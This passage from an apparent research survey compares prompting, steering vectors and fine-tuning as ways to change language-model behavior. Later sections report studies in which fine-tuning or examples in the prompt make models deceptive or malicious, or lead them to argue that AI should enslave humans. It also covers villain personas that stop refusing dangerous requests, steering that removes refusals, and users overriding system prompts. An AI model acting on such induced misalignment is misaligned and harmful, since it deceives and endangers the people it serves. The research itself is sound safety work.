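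Gradient descent on this model tends toward matrices with a small nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. For the first matrix, the norm is $1+|x|$, which is smallest at $x=0$, so the model learns nothing about Bob's wife. For the second, the norm falls from 2.24 at $x=0$ to its minimum of 2 at $x=1$, so the lowest-norm matrix that fits the facts and the identities also contains the reverse fact.

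Ma and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on 100 invented couples. Plain identities such as "The name of Alice is Alice" did not work, and the model often answered that the wife of Bob is Bob. Accuracy rose from near zero to about 50% when they replaced that sentence with "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and repeated each original fact six times. The new sentence makes Alice the answer to a question about a wife, which is close to the training signal that Coda-Forno and colleagues found necessary. The model still has to generalize, because no training sentence gives Alice as the answer to a question that names Bob.

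Accuracy fell sharply as the names got longer, from nearly 100% when each name was a single-token number to about 50% for two-token names and 10% for three-token names. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, offer a possible explanation. They trained standard transformers on facts in which each person was a single learned vector instead of a name, with many other facts shown in both directions. These models could reverse new facts, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.81 to 0.98, where 1 means that the right answer always comes first. These are upper estimates, because Wang and Sun reported the best result from any point in a very long training run. They suggest that with ordinary names, a model forms one representation of Bob in its lower layers when it reads the name and another in its upper layers when it predicts the name, and fails to connect the two. When the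 fact is in the prompt, the connection matters less, because attention can find the matching words and read off the name next to them.

### Many examples and new skills

Fine-tuning does better than in-context learning when the model has to learn a pattern from many examples and the test looks like the training data. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, tested 18 models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters on strings from artificial grammars, using up to 1,024 examples. They measured how well a model could tell a new valid string from one with a single mistake by checking which string it assigned a higher probability. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

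Every fine-tuned model eventually scored above 0.99. With up to 32 examples in the prompt, model families averaged between 0.59 and 0.78. Fine-tuning scored higher than prompting in most models, and the gap grew with more examples, though prompting came close in Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B. Prompting scores also depended more on which symbols were used to write the same grammar, and were lowest with tokens that models had rarely seen in their original training.

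The advantage disappeared when Ghosh and colleagues changed the grammar. They tested the models on versions with one to five altered rules, and both methods did well only on the version closest to the original. In Lampinen's experiments, by contrast, prompting was better at new uses of the same facts, such as reversing them. A reversed fact follows from what the model has read, but an altered grammar contains rules it was never taught.

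A test by Lampinen and colleagues falls in between. They invented a procedure for rewriting formulas, in which $2^x$ becomes $x^2$ and a sine becomes a "meep", and tested models on new combinations of familiar parts. Prompting did better with few examples but hardly improved with more, while fine-tuning improved steadily. Adding a comment such as "This looks like an exponential function multiplied by a trigonometric function" before each answer helped a model fine-tuned on eight examples. Putting the same comment after the answer did not help, so the gain probably came from the model writing the comment before its answer at test time.

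These differences are hard to reconcile with the claim that a prompt acts as an ordinary gradient update on its text. An update that stored the celebrity facts as fine-tuning does would leave the model unable to reverse them, but prompted models reverse them almost perfectly. The model could be running gradient descent internally with a different loss that also trains the reverse direction, but then the prompt would not be equivalent to fine-tuning as people practice it.

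These results don't contradict the theorem about implicit weight updates, which establishes only that some change of weights reproduces the prompted answer to a given question. After fine-tuning on added inferences, a model can answer many reversed questions with one lasting set of weights. Fine-tuning is therefore limited by which weights next-token training finds, and a developer can change that limit by changing the training text.

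Ghosh and colleagues also tested whether strings that were improbable under a fine-tuned model were also improbable under the prompted one. The correlation was positive but below 0.8, and it tended to fall as the number of examples grew. This may seem surprising, since the two models should come to agree as they both approach the true grammar. Part of the fall may be an artifact, because once a model has learned the grammar well, valid strings differ little in per-token probability, and small errors can then dominate the correlation.

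## Benchmarks of prompting, steering and LoRA: success, reliability and side effects

The shop's owner may care only that the assistant answers formally and that its answers stay useful, not how it stores a fact. Benchmarks compare methods on such results by giving them the same tasks and scoring rules. The scores are also evidence about equivalence, because if a prompt, a vector and a LoRA update were interchangeable in practice, they should score about the same once researchers had tuned each method well.

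### How to score a steered answer

Suppose a customer asks when the shop opens tomorrow. With too little steering toward formality, the assistant answers "We open at 9, see you then!", which is correct and fluent but informal. With too much, it might answer "We are most honored, most honored, most honored", which is formal but doesn't answer the question. A benchmark that measured only formality would score the second answer higher.

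*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues that many later papers use, avoids this by having a language model grade each answer from 0 to 2 on three points: whether the wanted concept is present ($C$), whether the answer follows the user's instruction ($I$) and whether the text is fluent ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the grades,

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

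and is 0 if any grade is 0. Grades of 2, 1 and 2 give 1.5. Both of the shop's answers above would score 0, the first because it lacks the concept and the second because it ignores the question, although an ordinary average would give the first one 1.33. To score well, a method has to get all three things right in the same answer. An average of 1 over many answers is still ambiguous, since it could mean that all the answers are mediocre or that half are perfect and half are worthless.

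Most of the concepts are topics, such as "terms related to apple trees", that the model has to work into unrelated answers. Steering can be too weak or too strong, so each method is tried at several strengths on five instructions per concept, and the best strength is then tested on five others.

### Prompting first, fine-tuning second

The table shows AxBench scores for two Gemma 2 models, with the steering methods applied at layer 20. LoReFT is the main version of representation fine-tuning, and ReFT-r1 is a single-direction version that AxBench introduced.

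| Method | 2 billion parameters | 9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| LoReFT | 0.722 | 0.777 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.714 | – |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Difference-in-means vector | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |

The top three methods are almost tied in the smaller model, but prompting is well ahead in the larger one. The difference-in-means vector does badly in both.

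AxBench also tested how well each method detects a concept in a text, and difference-in-means was among the best. So the direction that best detects a concept in the activations may not be the best one for steering the model to express it.

The comparison in AxBench is less even than the data-matched experiments on facts, because the prompt describes the concept in words and may include examples, while the vectors and LoRA learn it from 72 example answers. AxBench therefore compares the methods as people might use them. A gap between two scores could come from the information each method received as well as from how it changes the model.

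### Better steering vectors

Several of the same researchers then worked on better ways to train a vector. The trained methods in AxBench learn by imitation, which means that training raises the probability of answers containing the concept. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, paired each of these answers with an ordinary answer to the same instruction. Their method, RePS, trains a vector $w$ so that the model prefers the first answer when $w$ is added and the ordinary one when its direction is removed:

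$$h \leftarrow h - \frac{\max(0,\; h\cdot w)}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

With $w = (1,0)$, this changes an activation of $(3,1)$ to $(0,1)$ but leaves $(-3,1)$ unchanged, because $(-3,1)$ already points away from the concept.

On Gemma 2 9B, a RePS vector scored 0.892, closer to the prompt's 1.075 than any earlier steering vector. A vector trained by imitation in the same study scored 0.788, whereas an earlier imitation-trained vector, whose strength stayed fixed at 1 during training, had scored only 0.024. Wu and colleagues varied the strength during training and tuned every method more thoroughly, and these changes apparently raised the score much more than the new objective did.

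Prompts scored 1.486 and 1.547 on two newer models, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, while RePS vectors scored 1.230 and 1.269, and LoRA adapters trained with RePS scored 0.950 and 0.982. These scores are not comparable with those for Gemma 2, because the researchers changed the dataset and allowed longer answers. LoRA's lower scores are surprising, since an adapter can make more complicated changes than a single vector. Wu and colleagues say that a more thorough search for settings might raise them.

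*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* introduces PrOSV, which adds the steering vector only to a few tokens at the beginning and end of the prompt, and learns the vector's strength together with its direction. The table compares PrOSV with prompting and with a RePS vector that acts on every token.

| Model | Prompt | RePS vector | PrOSV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.698 | 0.756 | 0.803 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.075 | 0.892 | 0.905 |
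| Qwen 2.5 32B | 1.060 | 0.947 | 1.102 |

PrOSV beats the prompt on two of the three models. It changes the keys and values that the model stores for those few tokens. An ordinary prompt also acts through stored keys and values, so the more successful kind of vector works more like a prompt.

The same is true of a method that beat prompting on both Gemma 2 models. Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, trained a small network $v$ that reads a description of the concept $c$ in words and moves the activations in $N$ steps, usually three:

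$$h_{k+1} = h_k + \frac{T}{N}\, v(h_k, t_k, c)$$

Here $t_k$ is the network's progress through the steps, given to it as an input, and $T$ sets the strength. If $v$ depended only on the concept, the steps would add up to $T\,v(c)$, an ordinary steering vector. On concepts absent from the training data, the network scored 1.015 with the 2-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.762 for prompting, and 1.113 with the 9-billion-parameter model, compared with 1.091. The lead of 0.022 on the larger model may be noise, since the 95% confidence interval on the smaller model extended almost 0.05 in each direction.

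This network is much larger than a single vector. It has 98 million parameters for the smaller model and 255 million for the larger one, and it was trained on 16,000 concepts. When trained on 1,900 concepts, it still did worse than prompting. So a steering method can match a prompt on AxBench, but this one needed a trained component that takes an instruction as input.

Sparse autoencoders also did better in later tests. Arad and colleagues raised the autoencoders' score on Gemma 2 9B from 0.191 to 0.546 by choosing the features more carefully. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) came close to LoRA's score by using labeled data to select and name the features. The original scores were evidently low largely because of which features were chosen.

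### A vector with LoRA's formula

A rank-one LoRA update adds a vector $b$ multiplied by $a \cdot h$, so the amount depends on the input. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, gave a steering vector the same flexibility:

$$h \leftarrow h + (a \cdot h + \beta)\,d$$

They first extract the direction $d$ from labeled prompts, as in ordinary steering, and keep it fixed. They then learn $a$ and $\beta$ for each block from ten example answers. If $a$ is zero, the result is a steering vector of constant strength.

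They compared this contextual steering with LoRA and a version of ReFT, both also of rank one, on 11 tasks. These included solving math problems step by step, translating, coding in C++ and making film reviews more positive. The prompts did not mention the task, so the change to the model had to supply it. The table gives average accuracy in percent over ten of the tasks. It omits getting models to stop refusing harmful requests, where only the two steering methods worked.

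| Model | Contextual steering | LoRA | ReFT | Constant steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 58.3 | 62.4 | 65.1 | 52.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 86.3 | 78.8 | 76.8 | 64.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5 | 82.9 | 73.7 | 74.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.4 | 77.9 | 84.9 | 75.1 |

Contextual steering did best on all but the smallest model. It also used more data, taking its direction from up to 200 labeled prompts that LoRA and ReFT didn't use. Such labels are inexpensive, so this is a practical advantage, but the result doesn't show that steering learns more than a weight update from the same information.

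The comparison with constant steering is fairer, since both methods use the same directions. Constant steering was about as good at making reviews positive (86% against 87.5%) and better at producing overly elaborate vocabulary (82% against 77%). It was much worse at step-by-step math (42% against 76%) and translation (43% against 65%). This fits the earlier finding that one fixed vector works when every input needs roughly the same change. The shop's formal register is more like the first two tasks, so a constant vector may be enough for the owner.

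Hsu and colleagues also replaced the extracted directions with random ones. Constant steering then failed almost completely, scoring 32% on Qwen 2.5 7B. Contextual steering still scored 72%, down from 86.5% with the extracted directions. It learns its coefficients using around 3,600 adjustable numbers in each block, which is apparently enough to make even a random direction useful. Successful steering along a direction is therefore weak evidence that the direction represents the behavior.

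The directions that LoRA and ReFT learned were also poor at detecting the concepts. Averaged over the blocks of the Qwen model, they identified the concept in 71% and 69% of cases, compared with 66% for random directions and 96% for the extracted ones. LoRA and contextual steering can thus succeed at the same task by moving the activations in directions with very different meanings, so similar scores don't establish a shared mechanism.

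### Which behaviors a vector can produce

Bas and Novak tested 50 behaviors on Llama 3.1 8B and also compared a difference-in-means vector with a prompt of the form "You are …". GPT-4.1 graded how strongly each answer showed the behavior on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Kind of behavior | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behavior, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
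| Character types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering was competitive for personality traits and misaligned behavior, and poor for characters and public figures. It also did more damage to the text. Coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting, and relevance to the question averaged 44 with steering and around 80 with prompting. The steering averages cover all the trials, apparently including strengths so high that the text fell apart, so a well-chosen strength should cost less. (The study describes fine-tuning as a third method but reports no scores for it.)

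Steering may fail to make Llama impersonate Marie Curie because Bas and Novak add one averaged vector at a single layer, layer 15, for every behavior. They conclude instead that a vector can change a model's disposition but can't supply the knowledge the impersonation needs. But Llama does well when prompted, so the model already contains that knowledge, and function vectors can make a model recall capital cities, so a vector can trigger factual recall.

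The owner also can't easily tell in advance whether a vector will work. Across the 50 behaviors, the size of the difference between the activations for positive and negative examples had a correlation of −0.05 with steering success.

In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) built steering vectors for 36 writing-style preferences in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They chose the layer and strength for each preference, requiring an average coherence of at least 75 out of 100. Formal tone, informal tone, bullet points and rhetorical questions were among the ten most successful preferences in both models. Rhyme, screenplay format and third-person perspective were among the ten least successful. Rhyme matters mostly at the ends of lines, but a constant vector is equally strong throughout the text. Some preferences worked well in only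 one model, such as emojis in Qwen and onomatopoeia in Llama.

The vectors came from answers to short general questions, such as how to improve one's public speaking. When Subbiah and colleagues used them for emails and summaries, many had a weaker effect, especially in summaries. The vectors for second-person writing and headers transferred poorly, while the one for tweet style had a much stronger effect. Part of this difference may come from the grading, which used different judge models and scales in the two settings. Even so, the shop's owner should test a formality vector on real customer messages before relying on it.

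Someone who wants answers that are formal, brief and full of bullet points needs several vectors at once. Subbiah and colleagues combined up to four, by making them orthogonal before adding them, applying them at different layers or averaging them. With every method, the traits became weaker and the text less coherent as the number of vectors grew. Averaging four vectors reduces each to a quarter of its strength, and raising the strength again makes the text less coherent.

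### The same vector can have opposite effects

A good average can hide many failures. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to study this systematically. They used 40 datasets of questions with two possible answers, and measured a model's preference for the answer $y_+$ that shows the target behavior over the other answer $y_-$:

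$$\mathrm{logit}(y_+) - \mathrm{logit}(y_-)$$

For each question, Tan and colleagues measured the logit (the score before the softmax) of the answer that shows the intended behaviour, minus the logit of the other answer. They varied the steering multiplier from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to this difference. The slope of the line is the question's steerability. If it is 2, raising the multiplier by 1 raises the difference by 2, and if it is negative, steering has the opposite of its intended effect.

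Suppose the slope is 2 for half the questions and −1 for the other half. The average is 0.5, so the vector seems to work modestly well, although it pushes half the answers the wrong way. In several datasets, steering had the opposite effect on almost half the questions, and every dataset had some such questions. Steering worked poorly on mostly the same datasets for Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B, so the problem seems to depend more on the behavior than on the model.

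With only two options, the difference in logits equals the log-odds, so the slope corresponds to the constant $a$ in Bigelow's formula, which should be the same for every prompt. Tan's results suggest that a single value of $a$ can describe averages over many prompts well without describing individual prompts.

Some of the variation came from the answer labels, which are unrelated to the behavior. A vector often worked better when the target answer was labeled "A" than when it was labeled "B", or the reverse, even though the researchers had balanced the labels when they extracted it. This bias explained much of the variation in some datasets and little in others. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) leaves open whether the deeper cause is that a fixed vector is too simple for the way models represent some behaviors.

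Tan and colleagues also tested the vectors on prompts with added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behavior. Vectors that worked well without these instructions usually still worked with them, though less well on average. They transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly with and without the added instruction. This is inconvenient because people mostly want steering for behavior the model doesn't already show.

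A persona in the prompt can also change a vector's effect. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* (2026) extracted vectors for the same traits, such as assertiveness, while the model played different characters. The vectors differed consistently between personas, and these differences matched differences in how the model behaved when steered. A formality vector that the shop's owner extracts from the ordinary assistant may work less well when the assistant plays a pirate for a promotion.

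These results show that a vector's average effect is a poor guide to its effect on one customer's question. Tan and colleagues did not measure how often an instruction backfires on individual questions, so the results do not show that prompts are more reliable.

### When users ask the model to drop the behavior

Prompting is easier to override than steering. To test this, Wu and colleagues tried to keep a concept out of the model's answers, the reverse of the usual task. Without pressure from the user, a system prompt forbidding the concept worked better than a steering vector. They then chose 20 rules that a program could check, and had users tell the model to ignore its system prompt. Higher scores mean the model followed the rule while still writing fluent, relevant answers.

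| | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt before the user's message | 0.427 | 0.275 |
| System prompt after the user's message | 0.171 | 0.135 |
| RePS vector | 0.870 | 0.734 |

The vector worked much better than prompts when the user told the model to ignore the rule. Prompts did worse in the larger model, which Wu and colleagues explain by its greater ability to follow instructions, including the user's. In a second test, on the 12-billion-parameter model, the user's message contained many examples of rule-breaking answers. The vector again did much better than a system prompt placed first, but only about as well as one placed last.

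The first test may favor the vector, because the researchers wrote the users' messages to defeat a system prompt. A user can tell the model to ignore a prompt, but not a vector. The vector also keeps acting while the model writes its answer, whereas the effect of a brief push may wear off. Neither test included LoRA, so they don't show whether behavior trained into the weights would hold up as well.

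*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* also had users ask the model to leave out the concept it was supposed to mention. Prompts were the easiest to override, and vectors acting on every token at full strength were the hardest. But those vectors also did the most damage to the model's other abilities. The next table shows Qwen 2.5 32B's accuracy on math problems and general-knowledge questions while it was steered toward unrelated concepts. The last column gives the AxBench score of its math answers.

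| | Math | General knowledge | AxBench score on math |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 97.0% | 74.0% | – |
| Prompt | 93.4% | 63.8% | 1.47 |
| Vector on every token | 6.6% | 41.1% | 0.75 |
| PrOSV | 78.2% | 58.4% | 1.04 |

The constant vector almost destroyed the model's ability to do math. Reducing its strength did not solve the problem, because this also made the concept easier for users to suppress. PrOSV was a better compromise, but it still lowered the math score by 19 percentage points. It was also clearly worse than the prompt at expressing the concept in this test, although it had beaten the prompt in the main AxBench test. This may be because the math prompts were around 1,000 tokens long and PrOSV changed only a few of those tokens.

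The table also shows a weakness of the AxBench score. The constant vector averaged 0.75 out of 2, so more than a third of the answers must have scored above zero, yet fewer than 7% were correct. The instruction-following grade measures whether an answer addresses the question, not whether it is correct, so a formal reply from the shop with the wrong opening time could score perfectly.

### Eight criteria for choosing a method

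Since no method is best at everything, Ostermann and colleagues compare methods on eight criteria:

- reliability: stable behavior over repeated trials and small changes in the input
- generalization: success in settings absent from the training data
- specificity: little effect on other behavior
- compute efficiency: low cost in training and use
- data efficiency: success with few or noisy examples
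- composability: the ability to combine several changes
- usability: ease of applying and testing the method
- reversibility: the ability to undo the change without lasting effects

They rate prompting as needing few resources but mixed in reliability and generalization. Full fine-tuning is reliable on the target task but needs many resources, and it can make a model forget other things. LoRA needs fewer resources than full fine-tuning, but separate LoRA updates are hard to combine. They present steering as a way to make local changes that are easy to undo.

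These ratings summarize the literature and are not measurements. A plus means that studies commonly demonstrate the property, and a minus means that they consistently report a problem. A zero can mean that the evidence is mixed, the result depends heavily on the task or few people have studied the question. A single rating also covers very different versions of a method. Judged by math accuracy, steering has poor specificity with a constant vector (6.6%) and much better specificity with PrOSV (78.2%).

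### What can change a ranking

Tuning the settings may matter as much as the choice of method. Wu and colleagues tried 72 combinations of settings for each method on the smaller Gemma models and 168 on the larger ones, and still suspected that LoRA could do better. Ordinary steering vectors also require a search for a good strength for each behavior. On Qwen 2.5 7B, this search took Hsu and colleagues about an hour per task, while training their contextual version took under three minutes.

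Steering saves little memory compared with prompting. *On representation steering*, by AxBench's lead author, points out that a 100-token prompt takes up only about 2.5% of the memory the model uses for a 4,096-token context. A vector takes up even less, but the saving is too small to justify worse results, so new steering methods should always be compared with a prompt.

The range of model sizes is another limitation. The AxBench results come from models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, and the largest model in any of these comparisons has 70 billion. The effect of size is unclear. RePS vectors beat prompting on Gemma 2 2B and fell well behind on Gemma 3 27B, but PrOSV beat prompting on Qwen 2.5 32B. Larger models generally follow instructions better, which should help prompting but also makes it easier for users to override a prompt.

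Other language models assigned most of the grades. In the experiments with RePS and PrOSV, GPT-4o-mini both wrote the example answers for training and graded the results, so it may have given higher grades to methods that imitate its own style. Bas and Novak warn that a judge may also grade an exaggerated version of a trait above a realistic one. This problem affects Wu's tests with hostile users less, because a program checked whether each answer obeyed the rule and the judge graded only fluency and relevance.

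## The same persona or misbehavior installed by different routes

A benchmark score averages over many tasks, so it is a poor measure of any single behavior. Suppose the shop's owner wants the model to play a pirate for the summer sale, and can use a prompt, a steering vector or fine-tuning. All three versions may greet customers with "Ahoy" but differ in whether they cheat them. Researchers have compared methods in this way for fictional villains, personality traits and misbehavior that goes beyond what the examples showed.

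### Misbehavior from narrow examples

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user about them. The model then gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and argued that AI should enslave humans, even on subjects unrelated to code. The effect disappeared when the training data included a harmless reason for the insecure code, such as teaching computer security, so writing insecure code was not enough to cause it. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly plant flaws.

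The size of the effect depended heavily on which questions were asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the often quoted 20% rate comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

A prompt can have a similar effect. Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, put narrow bad examples in the prompts of models from the Gemini, Kimi-K2, Grok and Qwen families, then asked harmless questions on other subjects. With 16 examples, 1 to 24% of the answers were misaligned, depending on the model and the subject of the examples. In some cases two examples were enough. Letting the models reason before answering did not reliably prevent misalignment, and larger models were usually more susceptible.

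These rates overlap with those for fine-tuning, but the models and questions differ, so the overlap doesn't show that the routes are equally strong. The effect of the examples' subject also seems to differ between routes. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, an earlier version of Afonin's study found rates of 2 to 17% for medical and security examples and zero for insecure code, although fine-tuning GPT-4o on the same insecure code had made it misbehave. Similarly, the bird names changed a model's persona only through fine-tuning.

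Afonin and colleagues explain the effect as a conflict between a model's learned tendencies to behave safely and to continue in the manner of its context. Instructing the models to put safety first reduced the misalignment, and instructing them to put the context first increased it. Both results fit this explanation, but they would also fit others. If the examples had led the model to adopt a malicious character, an instruction to follow the context would probably strengthen that character.

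The explanation also doesn't apply to fine-tuning without changes. A fine-tuned model gives misaligned answers with no bad examples in the prompt, so its safety training has no such examples to conflict with. Either the two routes produce similar answers for different reasons, or the conflict is a special case of something more general, such as competition between two characters.

### How often fine-tuning has this effect

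To see how common the effect is, Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code, and trained a second copy of each on secure code. Both copies then completed 240 neutral sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code wrote about tracking the person down with a gun. Schreiber and Goldstein had another language model score every completion from 0 to 10, and measured misalignment as the difference between the two copies' scores.

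Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, the two largest chat models in the study, showed a statistically significant gap in both training runs. Three others showed one in a single run. This count depends partly on the significance cutoff, since in the first run Qwen3-235B's gap of 1.02 points was significant and Llama 3.1 70B's gap of 0.99 was not. Still, the models differ a lot, as DeepSeek-V3.1 had gaps of 3.06 and 4.42 points.

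Misalignment also appeared late in training. In the seven runs that produced it, the models had on average learned 93% of the coding task before their answers became significantly worse than those of the secure copies. Stopping training early could therefore have avoided most of the damage with little loss of performance on the task. Comparing a prompt with the final model would have measured the effect of the last few training steps.

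Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested more kinds of training data. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviors separately, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination, on prompts outside the subject of the training data. For each behavior they compared its rate $r$ before training with its rate $r'$ afterwards:

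$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

If deception rises from 20% to 60%, the shift is 0.4 out of a possible 0.8, or 0.5. Averaged over behaviors and datasets, the shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8 27B, with no clear relation to size. The largest model here had 70 billion parameters, so these results are compatible with Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that consistent misalignment appears only above 200 billion, but they show that much smaller models can be susceptible to other data. Insecure code had little effect in this study too, with an average misalignment rate of zero on Betley's eight questions.

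There is reason for caution about the extremes of this ranking. Ministral lost almost 7 points on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may be mistakes. Only a quarter of Qwen3.8's layers have attention. In the rest, the LoRA adapters left the main pathway between tokens unchanged, which may have protected the model. Each model was also trained only once on each dataset.

Models that give misaligned answers equally often can still misbehave in different ways. Domingues and colleagues found 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates of misaligned answers on Betley's eight questions. In 68% of the pairs, at least one of the eight behaviors differed by more than 0.20. Training on one dataset of wrong math answers left the rate on Betley's questions at zero but shifted deception by 0.31. So even if a prompted model and a fine-tuned one both gave misaligned answers 10%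 of the time, one might be mostly deceptive and the other mostly abusive.

### Four ways to become Voldemort

In *Personascope* (2026), Berczi, Kim and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the persona of Lord Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, in four ways: 32 biographical examples in the prompt, a two-sentence system prompt, ordinary fine-tuning, and fine-tuning in which a pair of tags triggers the character.

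They summarized the results in two scores from 0 to 1. Persona-Adoption Depth measures identity. It rises if the model introduces itself as Voldemort, denies being an AI or playing a role, and keeps this up when told to step out of character. Value Drift measures harm. It rises if the model stops refusing dangerous requests, gives misaligned answers to Betley's questions and to a set of moral questions, or gives in over a longer conversation. (One of its six parts is different, and checks whether Voldemort claims to know things such as modern programming.)

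The table includes a shorter system prompt that Berczi and colleagues tried as a check.

| How GPT-4.1 became Voldemort | Identity | Value drift |
|---|---|---|
| 32 examples in the prompt | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning with tags, tags present | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| System prompt: be Voldemort and answer in character | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| System prompt: "You are Lord Voldemort." | 0.85 | 0.18 |

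All four main versions gave Voldemort's name when asked who they were. When asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version with examples refused. The tagged version suggested restrictive media laws, the ordinary fine-tuned version suggested finding compromising secrets, and the version with the system prompt suggested turning the public against the journalists. A test that only asked for the model's name would have made all four look equivalent.

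Berczi and colleagues found, to their surprise, that the system prompt matched or exceeded ordinary fine-tuning on every part of the identity score, for both Voldemort and Stalin, although fine-tuning scored higher on a few measures of harm. Four versions of the instruction to stay in character gave similar results, with value drift between 0.56 and 0.66. The character's name alone produced a strong identity but much less harm.

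Two system prompts can therefore differ more in value drift (0.64 and 0.18) than a system prompt and fine-tuning do (0.64 and 0.41). The two prompts use the same route, so the difference between them must come from their content. Differences between routes may also come from content, because the four versions did not receive the same information. The long system prompt instructs the model to answer everything as Voldemort would, while the examples contain only facts about his life and don't specify whether the user wants his opinions too.

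The starting model also matters. With the system prompt, Llama 3.3 70B reached an identity score of 0.96 and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.35, and examples in the prompt had almost no effect on Claude. Claude rarely refused to answer the identity questions, but it mostly answered as itself. Berczi and colleagues think the likely reason is that Anthropic trained Claude to have its own character. If so, a trained persona can resist a prompted one, but they couldn't train the character out of Claude to test this.

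All these scores come from small samples. Most combinations of model, persona and route had eight answers per question, and the four main versions of Voldemort had 32. The confidence intervals leave out the variation between training runs. The wording of the questions was a bigger problem. One question about Voldemort's knowledge scored 0.94 with a leading wording and 0.55 with an open one. The scores in the table use open wordings where possible. A second judge model ranked the four routes in the same order.

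### Trained characters under pressure

A reader of *Personascope* doubted that a system prompt could instill a persona as deeply as fine-tuning, and cited an earlier study, *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025), that had found the opposite. *Open Character Training* gave Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B eleven personas, such as sarcastic, poetic, loving and misaligned, and compared a trained version of each with a system prompt and with activation steering.

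The training has two stages. First, a larger model receives about ten statements describing the character, such as a willingness to tease the user gently, and answers a wide range of questions in that character. The smaller model learns to prefer these answers to its own. In the second stage, the smaller model writes 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and trains on them.

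To test the personas, Maiya and colleagues gave the models 500 prompts with added instructions, such as telling them to ignore any role-play and answer as their real selves. They then used a classifier to identify the persona from each answer. System prompts did badly because the models often went back to sounding like an ordinary assistant. Steering worked much better in Llama and Gemma but did poorly in Qwen. Training gave the best results on average.

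This test scores a model higher for keeping its persona when the user asks it to stop. But a model that drops the persona on request is following instructions, and a shop owner might want it to stop talking like a pirate when a customer is upset. The result is still useful for comparing the routes. Wu and colleagues found that users override steering vectors less easily than a prompt, and this result extends that finding to trained weights.

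The second stage of training also made a large difference. In another test, the original model answered the first question in its usual style, and the trained model then continued the conversation. The table shows how well the classifier recognized the persona in the second answer, where 1 is perfect.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
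| Both stages | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

Both rows show fine-tuned models, so the gain of up to 0.20 comes from the extra training. This helps reconcile the study with *Personascope*, where fine-tuning used biographical facts and taught the model little about how Voldemort would answer ordinary questions. Maiya and colleagues trained on thousands of answers written in character. Their models were also much smaller than GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, and probably worse at following a system prompt. The two studies disagree about which route is stronger, but in each study the stronger route had better material or a more suitable model.

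Trained characters also gave more coherent answers, according to a judge model. It preferred their answers to steered ones in 78 to 94% of comparisons, and to system-prompted ones in 89% of comparisons for Llama, 93% for Qwen, but only 57% for Gemma. The judge, GLM 4.5 Air, had also written the example answers for training, so it may have favored a style like its own.

### Five personality traits by three routes

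*Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation* (Handa, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is the widest comparison on ordinary personality traits. The researchers tried to raise each of the Big Five traits (extraversion, agreeableness, neuroticism, openness and conscientiousness) using examples in the prompt, LoRA or steering vectors. A classifier measured how much the trait increased, on a scale from 0 to 1. They also tested general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and practical tasks with GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. The table averages the changes over the five traits. The study did not report steering results for Llama.

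| | Trait | MMLU, points | GAIA, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, examples | +0.69 | −7 | +8 |
| Gemma 2 2B, LoRA | +0.74 | −7 | −6 |
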